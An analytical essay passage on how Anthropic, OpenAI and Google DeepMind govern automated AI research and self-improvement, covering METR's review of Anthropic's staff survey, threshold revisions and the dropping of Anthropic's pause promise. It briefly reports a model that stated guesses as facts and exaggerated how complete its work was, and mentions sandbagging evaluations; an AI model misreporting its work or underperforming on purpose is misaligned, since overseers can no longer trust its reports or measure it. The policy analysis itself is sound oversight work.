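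DeepMind would have to hold a safety case review first if the model had reached an advanced level for machine learning research and the company regarded the month without supervision as a large-scale internal deployment. The review could cause a real delay, because someone would have to explain why the month would be safe. If the model had reached only a tracked level, DeepMind could start after a less demanding assessment.

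The case becomes harder if the experiment succeeds and, on 12 March, the model trains a better one and hands the remaining experiments over to it. If the new model was an agent that substantially advanced the frontier, OpenAI would have to test it before it took over and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group. The tests are largely automated and might be quick, but the group's members would need time to read the results, which could interrupt the loop. If the model improved itself in many small steps, however, each step might be too small to require new tests. DeepMind might need a second review if the new model reached a level that the old one had not. Anthropic would have to publish an analysis within 30 days of recognising the greater risk. If it recognised the risk on 12 March, the analysis would be due on 11 April, eleven days after the experiment had ended.

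## How a lab would know that the threshold has been reached

A lab's duties under these rules begin only when it concludes that a model has crossed a threshold, so a lab that measured badly could carry on without breaking them.

### Why the speedup is hard to measure

Labs usually test a model's research ability by setting it tasks that software can mark. Once models score close to the maximum on such a test, a far better model gets much the same result as a slightly better one, and researchers call the test saturated. Labs can write harder tests, but the work that models still find difficult tends to be vague and slow, such as deciding which of several half-promising projects to continue for another month. These tasks take a lot of work to set and mark.

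Asking the staff takes less work, and people who use a model all day notice things that no test would pick up. But they never see how long the same work would have taken without the model, and they tend to overrate its help, which is one reason Anthropic discounted its own poll in March.

Even an accurate productivity figure would not give the pace of AI progress. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reduces much of the problem to whether doubling research effort on algorithms, with the number of chips fixed, would at least double the algorithms' quality. If it would, the lab can run the equivalent of twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, their work doubles the quality again, and the loop sustains itself. If doubling the effort makes the algorithms only 1.4 times as good, the lab has 1.4 times as much AI labour for the next round,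 which multiplies their quality by about 1.2, and the round after that multiplies it by about 1.1. The effect fades unless the lab keeps adding chips.

Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, so two labs could report the same rise in output per engineer when only one was near runaway progress. Output is also a poor measure of productivity, as Anthropic conceded in June about its engineers' eightfold rise in code.

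A lab would also have to separate the agents' contribution from other causes of faster progress. If it buys more chips and hires more people in the same year as it adopts better agents, all three will speed it up, and it has no otherwise identical lab without the agents to compare itself with.

### A survey of sixteen people

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) was the first under its current policy and dealt mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model. It rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research "very low". Anthropic reasoned that if the model could not replace even an entry-level researcher at the company, it could not be close to automating AI research as a whole. Anthropic treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields, so it applied the same conclusion to them.

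Several of Anthropic's tests could no longer help show that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold. The model scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in an internal machine learning set. Another set used scaled-down versions of projects that Anthropic's researchers had worked on. Its designer had judged that a score below 0.6 would rule out a model equivalent to an entry-level researcher, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.613. It did less well on 45 hard software problems, solving about 21 on average. Anthropic also tracked how fast its models were improving and estimated, with low confidence, that exponential progress had been fairly steady for about a year.

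The main evidence was a survey. Anthropic asked 16 of its technical staff whether the model would have a better than even chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher after three months of improvements to the software around it. It included people from infrastructure jobs and general research channels to make the group more representative. Some of the respondents' experience was with earlier versions of the model.

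Anthropic reported that "none of the participants" believed the model met the threshold. Staff said it could not manage a vague, week-long task by itself and lacked the knowledge of the organisation needed to set priorities. They estimated that it raised their own productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%. Some of that spread may reflect differences between their jobs, but much of it is probably guesswork.

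### METR's review

METR began an official review of this argument in March, with access to the survey questions and some other unpublished material. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, METR agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish it. On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It was persuaded by its own tests of Opus 4.6 and by months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field.

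Anthropic had that second reassurance only because it had released the model, so a lab deciding whether to let a new internal model run experiments would not have it.

The survey's crucial question was too coarse. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so a researcher who put the chance at 45% had to give the same answer as one who put it at zero. If all sixteen had thought the chance was 40%, Anthropic would have reported the same result, though a 40% chance would hardly justify calling the risk very low.

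Five of the sixteen gave a different answer at first. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. It objected that Anthropic had followed up selectively with people whose answers implied more risk. Such follow-up could correct respondents who had overrated the model, but not those who had underrated it.

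One of the five never answered the question directly, and Anthropic counted that person as a no. Anthropic explained that the person "was clearly answering something different", which may be true, but the missing answer was still not a no. METR classed this as a significant issue in its original review and prepared an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the wording. The miscounted answer could not have changed the overall verdict, and it matters less than the fact that nearly a third of the respondents had not ruled the model out until Anthropic spoke to them.

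The survey's wording may have pushed people in the same direction. Its title included the name of the stricter safety level being considered, and according to the introduction, staff's answers would help rule that level in or out. The key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR recommended more neutral wording, a larger sample, and either an option for chances below 1% or a space to enter any percentage.

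A better survey would still have left a gap in the argument. AI might do all the engineering, run every experiment and analyse the results while people still chose the direction of research. It would not then have replaced the research staff, but METR pointed out that progress could still become massively faster. Anthropic's definition of the threshold included dramatic acceleration as well as full automation. The February case contained little evidence about acceleration beyond the estimate of steady progress, in which the company had low confidence. METR suggested tracking earlier signs, such as the efficiency of algorithms over time and spending on the various inputs to research.

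One limitation of the review was that Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic did not do so and made no redactions, and METR hopes to remove the veto from future reviews. The review's timing was a greater problem, because by the time it came out, Anthropic's researchers had already been using Mythos Preview, which it did not cover, for at least a month. METR had sent Anthropic a draft list of disagreements within three weeks of starting, so outside criticism can arrive before a review is finished. But that criticism would still have to cover the model that the lab is about to use.

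### Low risk, less confidence

In its August Risk Report, which covered events up to 15 July, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "low". This appears to be one step up from February's rating, though the blogger thezvi points out that the labels have no strict definitions. Anthropic was also less sure of its rating, for two reasons. According to Axios, its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". It was also seeing early signs of potential acceleration, as it restated in September. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company thought AI had sped up its research significantly but had not yet doubled its speed.

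Anthropic had built a new test, CoBench, to replace some of the saturated ones. The model being tested gets a snapshot of the company's code, logs, internal messages and documents from a past date, and has to find the root cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Another model marks the answer against the cause the engineers found. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%. Model 2, the unreleased model that staff were using heavily, scored 62.8%.

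The 22-point gap is useful evidence against full replacement, but CoBench doesn't always rank models as expected. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, ahead of its successor Mythos 5, even though, as thezvi notes, Anthropic had left out the tasks that Mythos Preview could do reliably. In September, Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic's staff found somewhat less useful for the same kind of work. The company suggested that Mythos 5.1 might be running shorter investigations. The test also measures only fault diagnosis, so a model could greatly speed up research without reaching 85%.

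Anthropic judges the pace of progress by combining the results of many benchmarks into one index, adapted from Epoch AI's, and checking whether new models fall on the earlier trend line. Mythos 5.1 scored 161.98, with a 95% confidence interval from 158.2 to 169.0. thezvi estimates that 1.5 points is about a month of progress, which makes the interval about seven months wide. Anthropic can measure the slope across many models more precisely than any one model's score, but only once those models exist. Anthropic acknowledges that its indicators lag and that it would have trouble detecting a very recent acceleration.

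The same graph shows a jump at Mythos Preview. Anthropic interprets it as a one-time event that moved the trend line upward, after which progress continued at the old rate, and the later models fit that interpretation. But when the jump happened, nobody could have known whether it was a single step or the first of several. A lab using Mythos Preview to design its next experiment would have needed to know which it was.

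By September, Anthropic had also changed its argument about replacing researchers. In February, it had tried to show that its model could not do the most junior research job and so was well short of the threshold. For Mythos 5.1, it argued that the model was not close to replacing its research staff, "especially relatively senior ones". It based this mainly on its own daily use of the model, which often stated guesses as facts, exaggerated how complete its work was and ignored important instructions. The judgement is believable, but thezvi had already noted that many engineers were suggesting AI could replace junior employees within several months. If they are right, Anthropic will soon be unable to rely on the February argument.

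METR tested Mythos 5.1 before its release. It had ten working days of access, scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of Anthropic's staff. The model did especially well in a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget. It did worse than experts at writing up open-ended research and at judging conceptual arguments. In findings that Anthropic reproduces, METR was uncertain but suspected that these abilities were not enough for full automation or drastic acceleration. It also said that it had not set out to check compliance with any particular threshold.

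In its other work on Anthropic, METR found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. In October, it estimated that the pace had roughly doubled. If AI accounted for 80% of that increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level. That could still satisfy Anthropic's policy, which requires an overall doubling, but automation need only plausibly account for a substantial part of it. However, METR's estimates ranged from far below the threshold to well past it. The threshold also concerns overall ability, whereas models tend to do best on well-defined tasks.

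With evidence this uncertain, the decision depends heavily on the burden of proof. In October 2024 Anthropic began requiring an affirmative case that its models were sufficiently far from a threshold, so doubt would have counted against going ahead. Under the present policy, Anthropic considers the automated research threshold met "if we determine" that one of its two conditions holds, which means that doubt now counts in favour of going ahead.

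### Changing the definition

Anthropic revised the threshold twice during these months. It described the 2 April changes as mostly clarifications but acknowledged "some substantive changes" to make the definition better reflect its intent. Researchers were already using Mythos Preview by then. The July revision took effect a week before the end of the period covered by the August Risk Report.

Under the July version, help from AI that only keeps overall progress steady does not count as acceleration. The slowdown that AI offsets could come from a sudden shortage of chips, or it could be gradual. For example, research might get harder each year, so that without AI a lab would make 100% of a normal year's progress in the first year, then 80%, 60% and 40% in the next three. If help from AI grows just fast enough to fill the gap, the lab makes one normal year's progress every year. By the fourth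 year, AI is making research go 2.5 times as fast as it otherwise would, but the trend line is still straight, so the lab has not met the condition for acceleration.

Anthropic excluded such cases because the trend may well stay straight, and the danger it has in mind is far more extreme than a doubling. In passages that thezvi quotes from the August report, the company describes AI research compounding until one year brings an effective scale-up of a thousand to ten billion times. If normal growth is ninefold a year, as in the policy's example, that is roughly three to ten and a half years of progress in one. Anthropic calls the doubling a potential early warning of this, and a lab whose progress is steady has not yet started to take off.

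But a threshold based on the trend line can fail to give early warning. In the gradual example, AI multiplies the speed of research by 1.25, then 1.67, then 2.5, and the next step in the pattern would be 5. If research stopped getting harder that year, the lab would make 5 × 40%, or twice, a normal year's progress, after several years in which the trend line had shown no acceleration. A threshold that also took account of how much the lab depended on AI would have given an earlier warning.

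In September, Anthropic reported such a case, in which internal use of recent models had been "a key factor in maintaining the current rate of progress", without clear signs of dramatic acceleration beyond that rate.

Anthropic is suspected of changing its thresholds as its models approach them. Thezvi thinks the new wording for automated research is harder to parse but acceptable, and objects instead to the habit of changing thresholds. He expects that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, Anthropic or any other leading lab would change the threshold or find some other way to ignore it. He also expects a lab to act if a model was obviously dangerous but hadn't technically crossed the threshold. He accepts that companies must sometimes loosen their rules, but thinks they should need much better reasons when a model is about to reach the limit, and should accept some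 real drawbacks even when they think the rule is silly.

On the published evidence, Anthropic did not need the July revision to clear any model. It cleared Mythos 5, released in June, for the same two reasons it gave for Mythos 5.1 in September: there had been no sustained doubling because of AI, and no model was close to replacing its staff. Soon after the revision, Anthropic also cleared Opus 5, whose research abilities it considered comparable to those of Mythos 5. If the August judgement was right that research was not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, the models were below the threshold even on the comparison that the July revision ruled out. The revision will affect the verdict once research is more than twice as fast as it would be without AI while the trend stays straight. Anthropic could answer much of the suspicion by publishing its verdict under both the old and new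 definitions whenever it changes them.

### When OpenAI's Critical threshold would apply

The delay before OpenAI's lagging indicator would apply depends on how the pace of research changes. The May 2026 critique *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* reached its estimate of about three years' worth of progress by taking "several months" to mean six months and assuming that the pace climbs from the 2024 rate to five times that rate, then stays there.

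Six months at five times the old pace gives 30 months of progress, or two and a half years. Getting to three years requires counting some of the period when the pace was still rising. If the pace rose evenly from one to five times the old pace over two months, it would average three times, adding six months of progress for a total of 36. Other assumptions give quite different totals.

| How the pace changes | Progress before the indicator applies, in months at the 2024 pace |
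|---|---|
| 3 months at 5 times | 15 |
| 6 months at 5 times | 30 |
| Even climb from 1 to 5 times over 6 months, then 6 months at 5 times | 48 |
| 2 months each at 5, 10 and 20 times | 70 |

Three years is therefore a reasonable middle estimate. The worst case is higher, because a lab that had reached five times the old pace might well keep accelerating, as the critique itself predicts. In the 30-month case, six months of the progress would have happened anyway at the ordinary rate, so the additional progress is two years.

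The critique also objects that OpenAI never defines a "generational improvement" or explains how to compare one release with another. It cites an Epoch AI estimate of algorithmic progress in pre-training, the first stage of building a model, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. The critique argues that if this is the field's best-measured trend, a fivefold acceleration might already fall within the measurement error.

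The top of the interval is about 3.2 times the bottom, so a fivefold change should be large enough to stand out, although an estimate made over only a few months would be less precise than Epoch AI's. A twofold change could easily go undetected, so the objection applies more strongly to Anthropic's threshold, which the critique holds up as the stricter example. Lowering the threshold gives earlier warning but makes it harder to tell when it has been reached.

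The framework gives no test for the leading indicator either, and OpenAI would be judging its own model. According to the critique, the documentation for GPT-5.5 mentions outside evaluators for biology, hacking, and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test), and self-improvement is the only tracked category without any. Self-improvement is also the category in which a Critical rating would require OpenAI to stop the work that keeps it competitive.

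The critique's alternative is to halt once models can do two-month tasks, since a good researcher working without AI needs roughly that long to write a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The critique describes the figure as somewhat arbitrary and says that having a concrete commitment in advance matters more. The length of task models could do was doubling about every three and a half months, and the hope was that this threshold would leave roughly two years to prepare.

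Even this rule would need to define "two months", which might mean about 340 working hours or about 1,460 calendar hours. The second is a little over four times the first, and at that rate of doubling the choice would move the halt by about seven months. Evaluators would also need tasks that long, and skilled people to attempt them for comparison, or models would reach the top of the tests' range before they reached the threshold.

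In the comments on the post, a reader argued for stopping immediately, since each new model shortens the path to superintelligence and makes a pause harder. The critic agreed that this would be ideal but thought people would more readily agree to stop at a future threshold.

The proposal does have a practical advantage over any threshold based on the pace of research. Outsiders mainly need access to a model to measure how long a task it can complete, whereas they need a lab's internal records to measure its pace of research. Anthropic removed many of its leading indicators of acceleration from the public version of its August report because they were sensitive. For a self-improvement experiment, outsiders would need access to the model the lab is using internally, before the experiment starts.

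## Rival labs and the rewriting of promises to pause

A lab might correctly determine that its model had crossed the threshold and still carry on, reasoning that if it paused, a less careful rival would get there first. All three labs have written some version of this reasoning into their safety frameworks, and Anthropic gave it as the main reason for dropping its promise to pause.

### The argument against pausing alone

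Anthropic argues in its current policy that the risk to society depends on what all the leading developers do. If one of them paused to build safeguards while others trained and released models without strong ones, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The lab that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research, presumably because that work needs the most capable models. Anthropic says this situation has not yet happened but is likely enough to prepare for.

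An example with invented numbers illustrates the argument. A careful lab and a rival are both trying to build an AI system that can replace their researchers. If the rival succeeds first, the chance of a catastrophe is 20%. If the careful lab succeeds first, the chance is 10%, or 5% if it has paused to do more safety work. When both labs go at full speed, each has a 50% chance of being first, but a lab that pauses alone has only a 20% chance. The rival could also pause, which would lower the chance of a catastrophe if it succeeds first from 20% to 5%.

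| Chance of catastrophe | Rival continues | Rival pauses |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful lab continues** | 15% | 9% |
| **Careful lab pauses** | 17% | 5% |

If the careful lab pauses alone, it comes first 20% of the time and its rival 80%, so the chance of catastrophe is (0.2 × 5%) + (0.8 × 20%) = 17%. Pausing alone therefore makes catastrophe slightly more likely, even though it makes the careful lab's own model safer. But if the rival pauses too, the careful lab's pause cuts the risk from 9% to 5%. A lab with these beliefs would pause only if its rival did too, which is roughly the position Anthropic took in June.

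The rival could reduce the risk even more by pausing, from 15% to 9%, whether or not the careful lab also paused. It might continue because it wants to win, or because it believes it is the careful one. Two labs could each follow Anthropic's reasoning in good faith, though at least one would be wrong about which was safer.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, says he believes that some companies not far behind the leaders would see a lone pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. If so, a lab could not win their cooperation by pausing first. He rejects the common description of the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both labs would be better off stopping together but each is tempted to continue.

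### When a lone pause is still the better choice

The result depends on the numbers. Let *p* be the careful lab's chance of being first if it continues, and *q* its chance if it pauses. Let *R* be the risk if the rival is first, *r* the risk if the careful lab is first without pausing, and *s* the risk if it is first after a pause. Pausing alone makes the world safer when:

*q* × (*R* − *s*) > *p* × (*R* − *r*)

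The expected safety gain from either pausing or continuing is the careful lab's chance of being first multiplied by how much safer the world is if it wins. In the example, pausing gives 0.2 × 15 = 3 percentage points and continuing gives 0.5 × 10 = 5, so continuing is better, though other assumptions can reverse this.

| What changes in the example | Risk if the lab continues | Risk if it pauses alone |
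|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15% | 17% |
| Large lead: 90% chance of being first, or 80% after a pause | 11% | 8% |
| The careful lab's model is nearly as dangerous as the rival's: 18% without a pause | 19% | 17% |
| Short delay: 45% chance of being first, and risk falls only to 8% | 15% | 14.6% |
| The pause teaches the lab nothing, so its risk stays at 10% | 15% | 18% |

A lab with a large lead can give up some of it to work on safety. A lab whose own model is very dangerous has little reason to hurry, because its winning would be hardly better than its rival winning. The second case is awkward for Anthropic because nobody can yet measure these risks precisely, and a company that does not know how to control a superhuman AI researcher can't be confident that its own would be only half as dangerous as someone else's.

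Anthropic's argument is about a lab that stops and falls behind, but a lab that postpones one self-improvement experiment for a month may lose very little ground. The argument applies better if the experiment itself would put the lab ahead, because the delay could then set the lab back by much more than a month of ordinary progress.

The example also leaves out the possibility that a pause would alarm people. Even with the original numbers, the careful lab's pause would lower the overall risk if it had more than a one in six chance of persuading the rival to pause as well. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, a research organisation, write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and could have spurred others to deal with the problem together.

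Karnofsky expects the reverse in the present political climate. He thinks a lone pause would make Anthropic look deluded, encourage its rivals, and probably help them raise money and recruit. One reason is that a lab may be unable for a long time to show that its model is either safe or dangerous. In May 2025, Anthropic adopted stronger safeguards against biological weapons because it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that halted its research on such evidence would struggle to persuade others to follow.

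Karnofsky also argues that the leading lab can most credibly propose that all labs stop, so a lab that falls behind loses influence over whether they do. He does not rule out one lab pausing alone. He has a private document describing circumstances that he thinks would call for this, and says he may adapt it for publication. But he objects to promising a pause in advance, because the right moment would depend on the politics of the time and on which evidence people found convincing.

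### What Anthropic promised in 2023

In its first policy, of September 2023, Anthropic took a very different view of rivals. It promised, in bold type on the second page, to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures for those models. It defined scaling to include better algorithms as well as more computing power, so the promise could have applied to AI-run research that made models more capable without a larger training run, although the policy did not yet have a threshold for AI research.

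Anthropic also said it would not count the effects of rivals' models when judging how dangerous its own model was. If rivals' models posed a catastrophic risk, it wrote in a footnote, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". Its stated reason was to avoid a race to the bottom, the same danger that its competitor provisions are now supposed to help prevent.

The first policy contained an exception, which Williams and Freund trace to a passage about an "extreme emergency". Anthropic might loosen its own restrictions if, for example, a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help to stop it. Ordinary commercial competition would not have qualified.

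In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement on the British government's proposals for AI safety, Anthropic described its policy as one it was adopting "unilaterally" and called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable aspect. Readers of the statement would have had little reason to expect that the pause would depend on rivals.

### A wider exception in 2024 and 2025

The second version of the policy, in October 2024, kept the promise but no longer limited the exception to extreme emergencies. Anthropic might lower the safeguards it required of itself if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and seriously endangered the world. It reasoned that its own addition to the danger would then be small. If it lowered its safeguards, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and invest significantly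 in persuading the US government to regulate.

In May 2025, Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The competitor clause was in a footnote to the rules for amending the policy. Someone who read only the summary would have thought the promise was unconditional.

If a model needed stronger security than Anthropic could provide at once, the company's rules barred it from training another model of equal or greater ability until the security was ready. Anthropic would monitor new models during training and pause if one became as capable as the first. Executives could approve temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance. If those could not adequately protect the model from theft, Anthropic would delete the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. The training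 rule could have delayed a self-improvement experiment, but it was about security, so Anthropic could resume training before it had finished its safeguards against misuse.

Anthropic also changed its requirements. In the same month that it put the stronger security standard into effect, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the people the standard was meant to stop. It argued that the few employees able to steal a model did not significantly change the risk. That may be correct, but the exclusion made the standard easier to meet, and meeting it meant Anthropic did not need to pause.

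SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management, had already lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5 in October 2024. It objected mainly that the second version of Anthropic's policy had replaced precise, measurable commitments with more qualitative ones. Anthropic argued at the time that the science of testing was too immature for fixed numbers to stay useful. SaferAI's objection is still reasonable, because a vague threshold gives a company more room to decide that it need not stop.

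### The promise removed

Anthropic dropped the promise in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026, and gave three connected reasons. Its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, the US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and one company might be unable to achieve the safeguards required at higher levels. As an example of the third problem, it cited RAND's judgement that the highest of its five security levels was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

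Karnofsky reports that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of models reaching the next thresholds for biological weapons and AI research within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect the models from state-backed thieves by then, except to pause, possibly for years, or to put so much into security that the effect would be similar. Anthropic therefore changed the rule when it could foresee that following it would delay its work.

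Karnofsky had been arguing for the change since February 2025, a month after joining the company full-time. Anthropic published two more versions of the policy that spring, and both kept the promise. A company can reasonably keep a rule while it debates replacing it, but outsiders relying on the promise did not know that the person leading the next rewrite wanted to remove it.

### When Anthropic still promises to delay

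Anthropic replaced the general promise with commitments for three scenarios, in an appendix on competitors. Two of these commitments require a delay. Both apply only to models that have crossed the automated research threshold, or soon will, so they are directly relevant to self-improvement experiments.

Anthropic's most demanding commitment applies when it is ahead. If it has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk. But the obligation lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it were six months ahead, it could resume work before the six months were up, whether or not it had contained the risk.

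Anthropic also promises that if its competitors are more careful than it is, it will delay until its precautions are at least as good as theirs. This promise applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk, so a single careless competitor would release Anthropic from it.

In the remaining scenario, one competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but "will not necessarily delay AI development and deployment". This provision also covers less dangerous models and may well improve safety, but it would not postpone an experiment.

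The appendix contains no commitment for when a rival is close behind and has weaker safeguards. In a second post about the new policy, the blogger thezvi calls this the most likely scenario and presumes that Anthropic would go ahead. His presumption is reasonable, because Anthropic argues that a lone pause would do harm in this situation. The same situation appears in the first and third rows of the second table, though in the third row a lone pause would still have been better.

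Even the promised delays depend on information Anthropic may not have. Outsiders did not know about Model 2 until Anthropic disclosed it in August, and Anthropic can't easily see what its rivals are using internally. It concedes that it often won't be able to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its judgement. Both delays require clear or strong evidence about other companies, so without that evidence Anthropic will usually be free to continue.

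Karnofsky considers both the benefits and the drawbacks of these commitments "pretty low". He wanted them to signal intentions, and thinks solving the coordination problem would take a different kind of mechanism.

The February version had only the three scenarios. On 2 April Anthropic added the sentence about strongly considering a pause in other cases, which makes it harder to accuse the company of having ruled out pausing alone. But Anthropic could comply with that sentence by considering a pause and deciding against it.

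In June, Anthropic went further, saying it expected to pause if its rivals verifiably did so. But this was a prediction about its own behaviour, and it assumed that somebody had first built systems to verify a pause. Anthropic wanted those systems to cover several countries and to prevent anyone from using a pause to overtake the others in secret. It acknowledged that a lone pause was "achievable immediately" but would mainly change which company was in front.

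### OpenAI's Charter and its later clause

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI worried that late-stage AGI development might become a race without time for safety precautions. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

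This promise is more generous than anything in the three labs' frameworks. In the example above, it would take the careful lab's rival out of the race. But OpenAI would first have to agree that the other project shared its values, took safety seriously and was close to success. It could avoid the obligation by disputing any of these, and its leaders would have strong financial reasons to do so. The Charter names no outside judge and does not specify how OpenAI would assist a competitor that did not want help.

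Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires for a kind of ability if another developer creates or releases a model with High or Critical ability of that kind without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to support its claim that they are stronger.

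These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's old footnote, which did not require the company to stay safer than its rival. The duty to confirm the rival's behaviour may matter most for self-improvement, because a lab can automate its research without releasing anything. OpenAI could test a rival's public model for hacking skills, but would struggle to prove that the rival had an unsupervised AI researcher. However, OpenAI makes all these judgements itself, and it could accept a great deal of risk while staying slightly safer than a reckless competitor.

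### Google DeepMind's wording

In the introduction to its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind wrote that some safeguards benefit society much less unless every relevant developer adopts them, and described these as recommendations for the whole industry. It said its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

DeepMind's clause is the loosest of the three. It does not specify how dangerous a rival's model must be, or require DeepMind to announce that it is relying on the exception. It also covers the protocols in general, while OpenAI's clause covers only the safeguards for one kind of ability.

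Between October 2024 and April 2025, each of the three labs adopted terms that let it weaken its safeguards if others did. If one lab does so, a second may cite the first, and a third can cite both. OpenAI's requirement to remain safer than its rival would slow this process but could not stop the other two labs from weakening their safeguards.

### Whether Anthropic broke its word

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, is the most detailed criticism of Anthropic's change. He thanks the company for announcing it openly and accepts that abandoning a bad promise may be right. But he argues that a company should still face consequences for breaking its word. People had relied on the promise when they decided whether to support Anthropic. The reversal will also make it harder for labs and governments to trust one another, and any joint pause would depend on that trust.

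He quotes an exchange in which a critic complained that the first policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read the policy. Hubinger argued in 2026 that he had only said where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, answered that the policy had left out the most important condition, whether Anthropic's leaders thought pausing was a good idea. Habryka also reported that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

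Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for this impression, but points out that the company had always reserved the right to revise the policy. He had seen few specific accounts of who promised what, or of who made important plans because of those promises. Drake Thomas, another employee, is more contrite. In remarks that thezvi reproduces, he admits that many staff, himself included, made the commitments sound much firmer than they turned out to be.

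The best argument for the change is that staff can report a danger more frankly when doing so doesn't automatically trigger a pause. Under the old rule, Anthropic would probably have had to pause if it concluded that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models fell short of those thresholds or that the safeguards were on track, though he does not think the company made unreasonable decisions as a result.

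This is a real advantage, because these measurements depend heavily on judgement. But the pressure came from the pause that crossing the threshold would trigger, and without that pause the threshold wouldn't delay anything. Anthropic could have kept the pause and reduced the pressure by having outsiders do the measuring.

Williams and Freund reacted negatively at first but came to defend the change, with reservations. They write that Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the last, because the exception would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. They also value the new Risk Reports, which cover some models that the public never sees.

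However, they think the change makes it more likely that Anthropic will deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and fear that other companies will weaken their own promises without offering anything in return. They also point out that if only collective action can solve the problem, as Anthropic argues, the company should press much harder for regulation than it has.

Jared Kaplan, whom Anthropic had put in charge of carrying out the policy, told *TIME* magazine that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". Karnofsky made a broader prediction. He did not believe that any leading AI company would pause alone, or slow down significantly, because of a policy like this. If he is right, Anthropic's earlier promise would not have caused a delay anyway. But he was not a neutral forecaster, because he helped decide what one of those companies would do. He is also married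 to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, as a comment on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* notes, and so has a personal interest in the company's success.

Thezvi says he will publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic pauses for an extended period and gives up something important to do so.

### How labs kept earlier pledges

Like Anthropic, other companies have made voluntary promises that proved weaker than they sounded, as the dispute over OpenAI's superalignment computing pledge shows. The broadest evidence concerns the commitments that companies made to the White House from July 2023, which covered eight areas, including testing models before release, protecting model weights from theft, and reporting publicly on what the models can do.

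In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) graded 16 companies on their publicly disclosed conduct, using a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

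A zero means the researchers found no public evidence of compliance, and companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. The scores therefore understate what the companies did by an unknown amount. They are still worrying for anyone relying on promises like Anthropic's old training rule, which allowed training to continue only if the model's weights were secure, because an outsider could not have checked whether most of these companies met such a condition.

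The White House commitments were also relatively easy to keep, and none required a company to stop training a model. But at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish safety frameworks and to define the risks they would consider intolerable. In the extreme, they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those limits.

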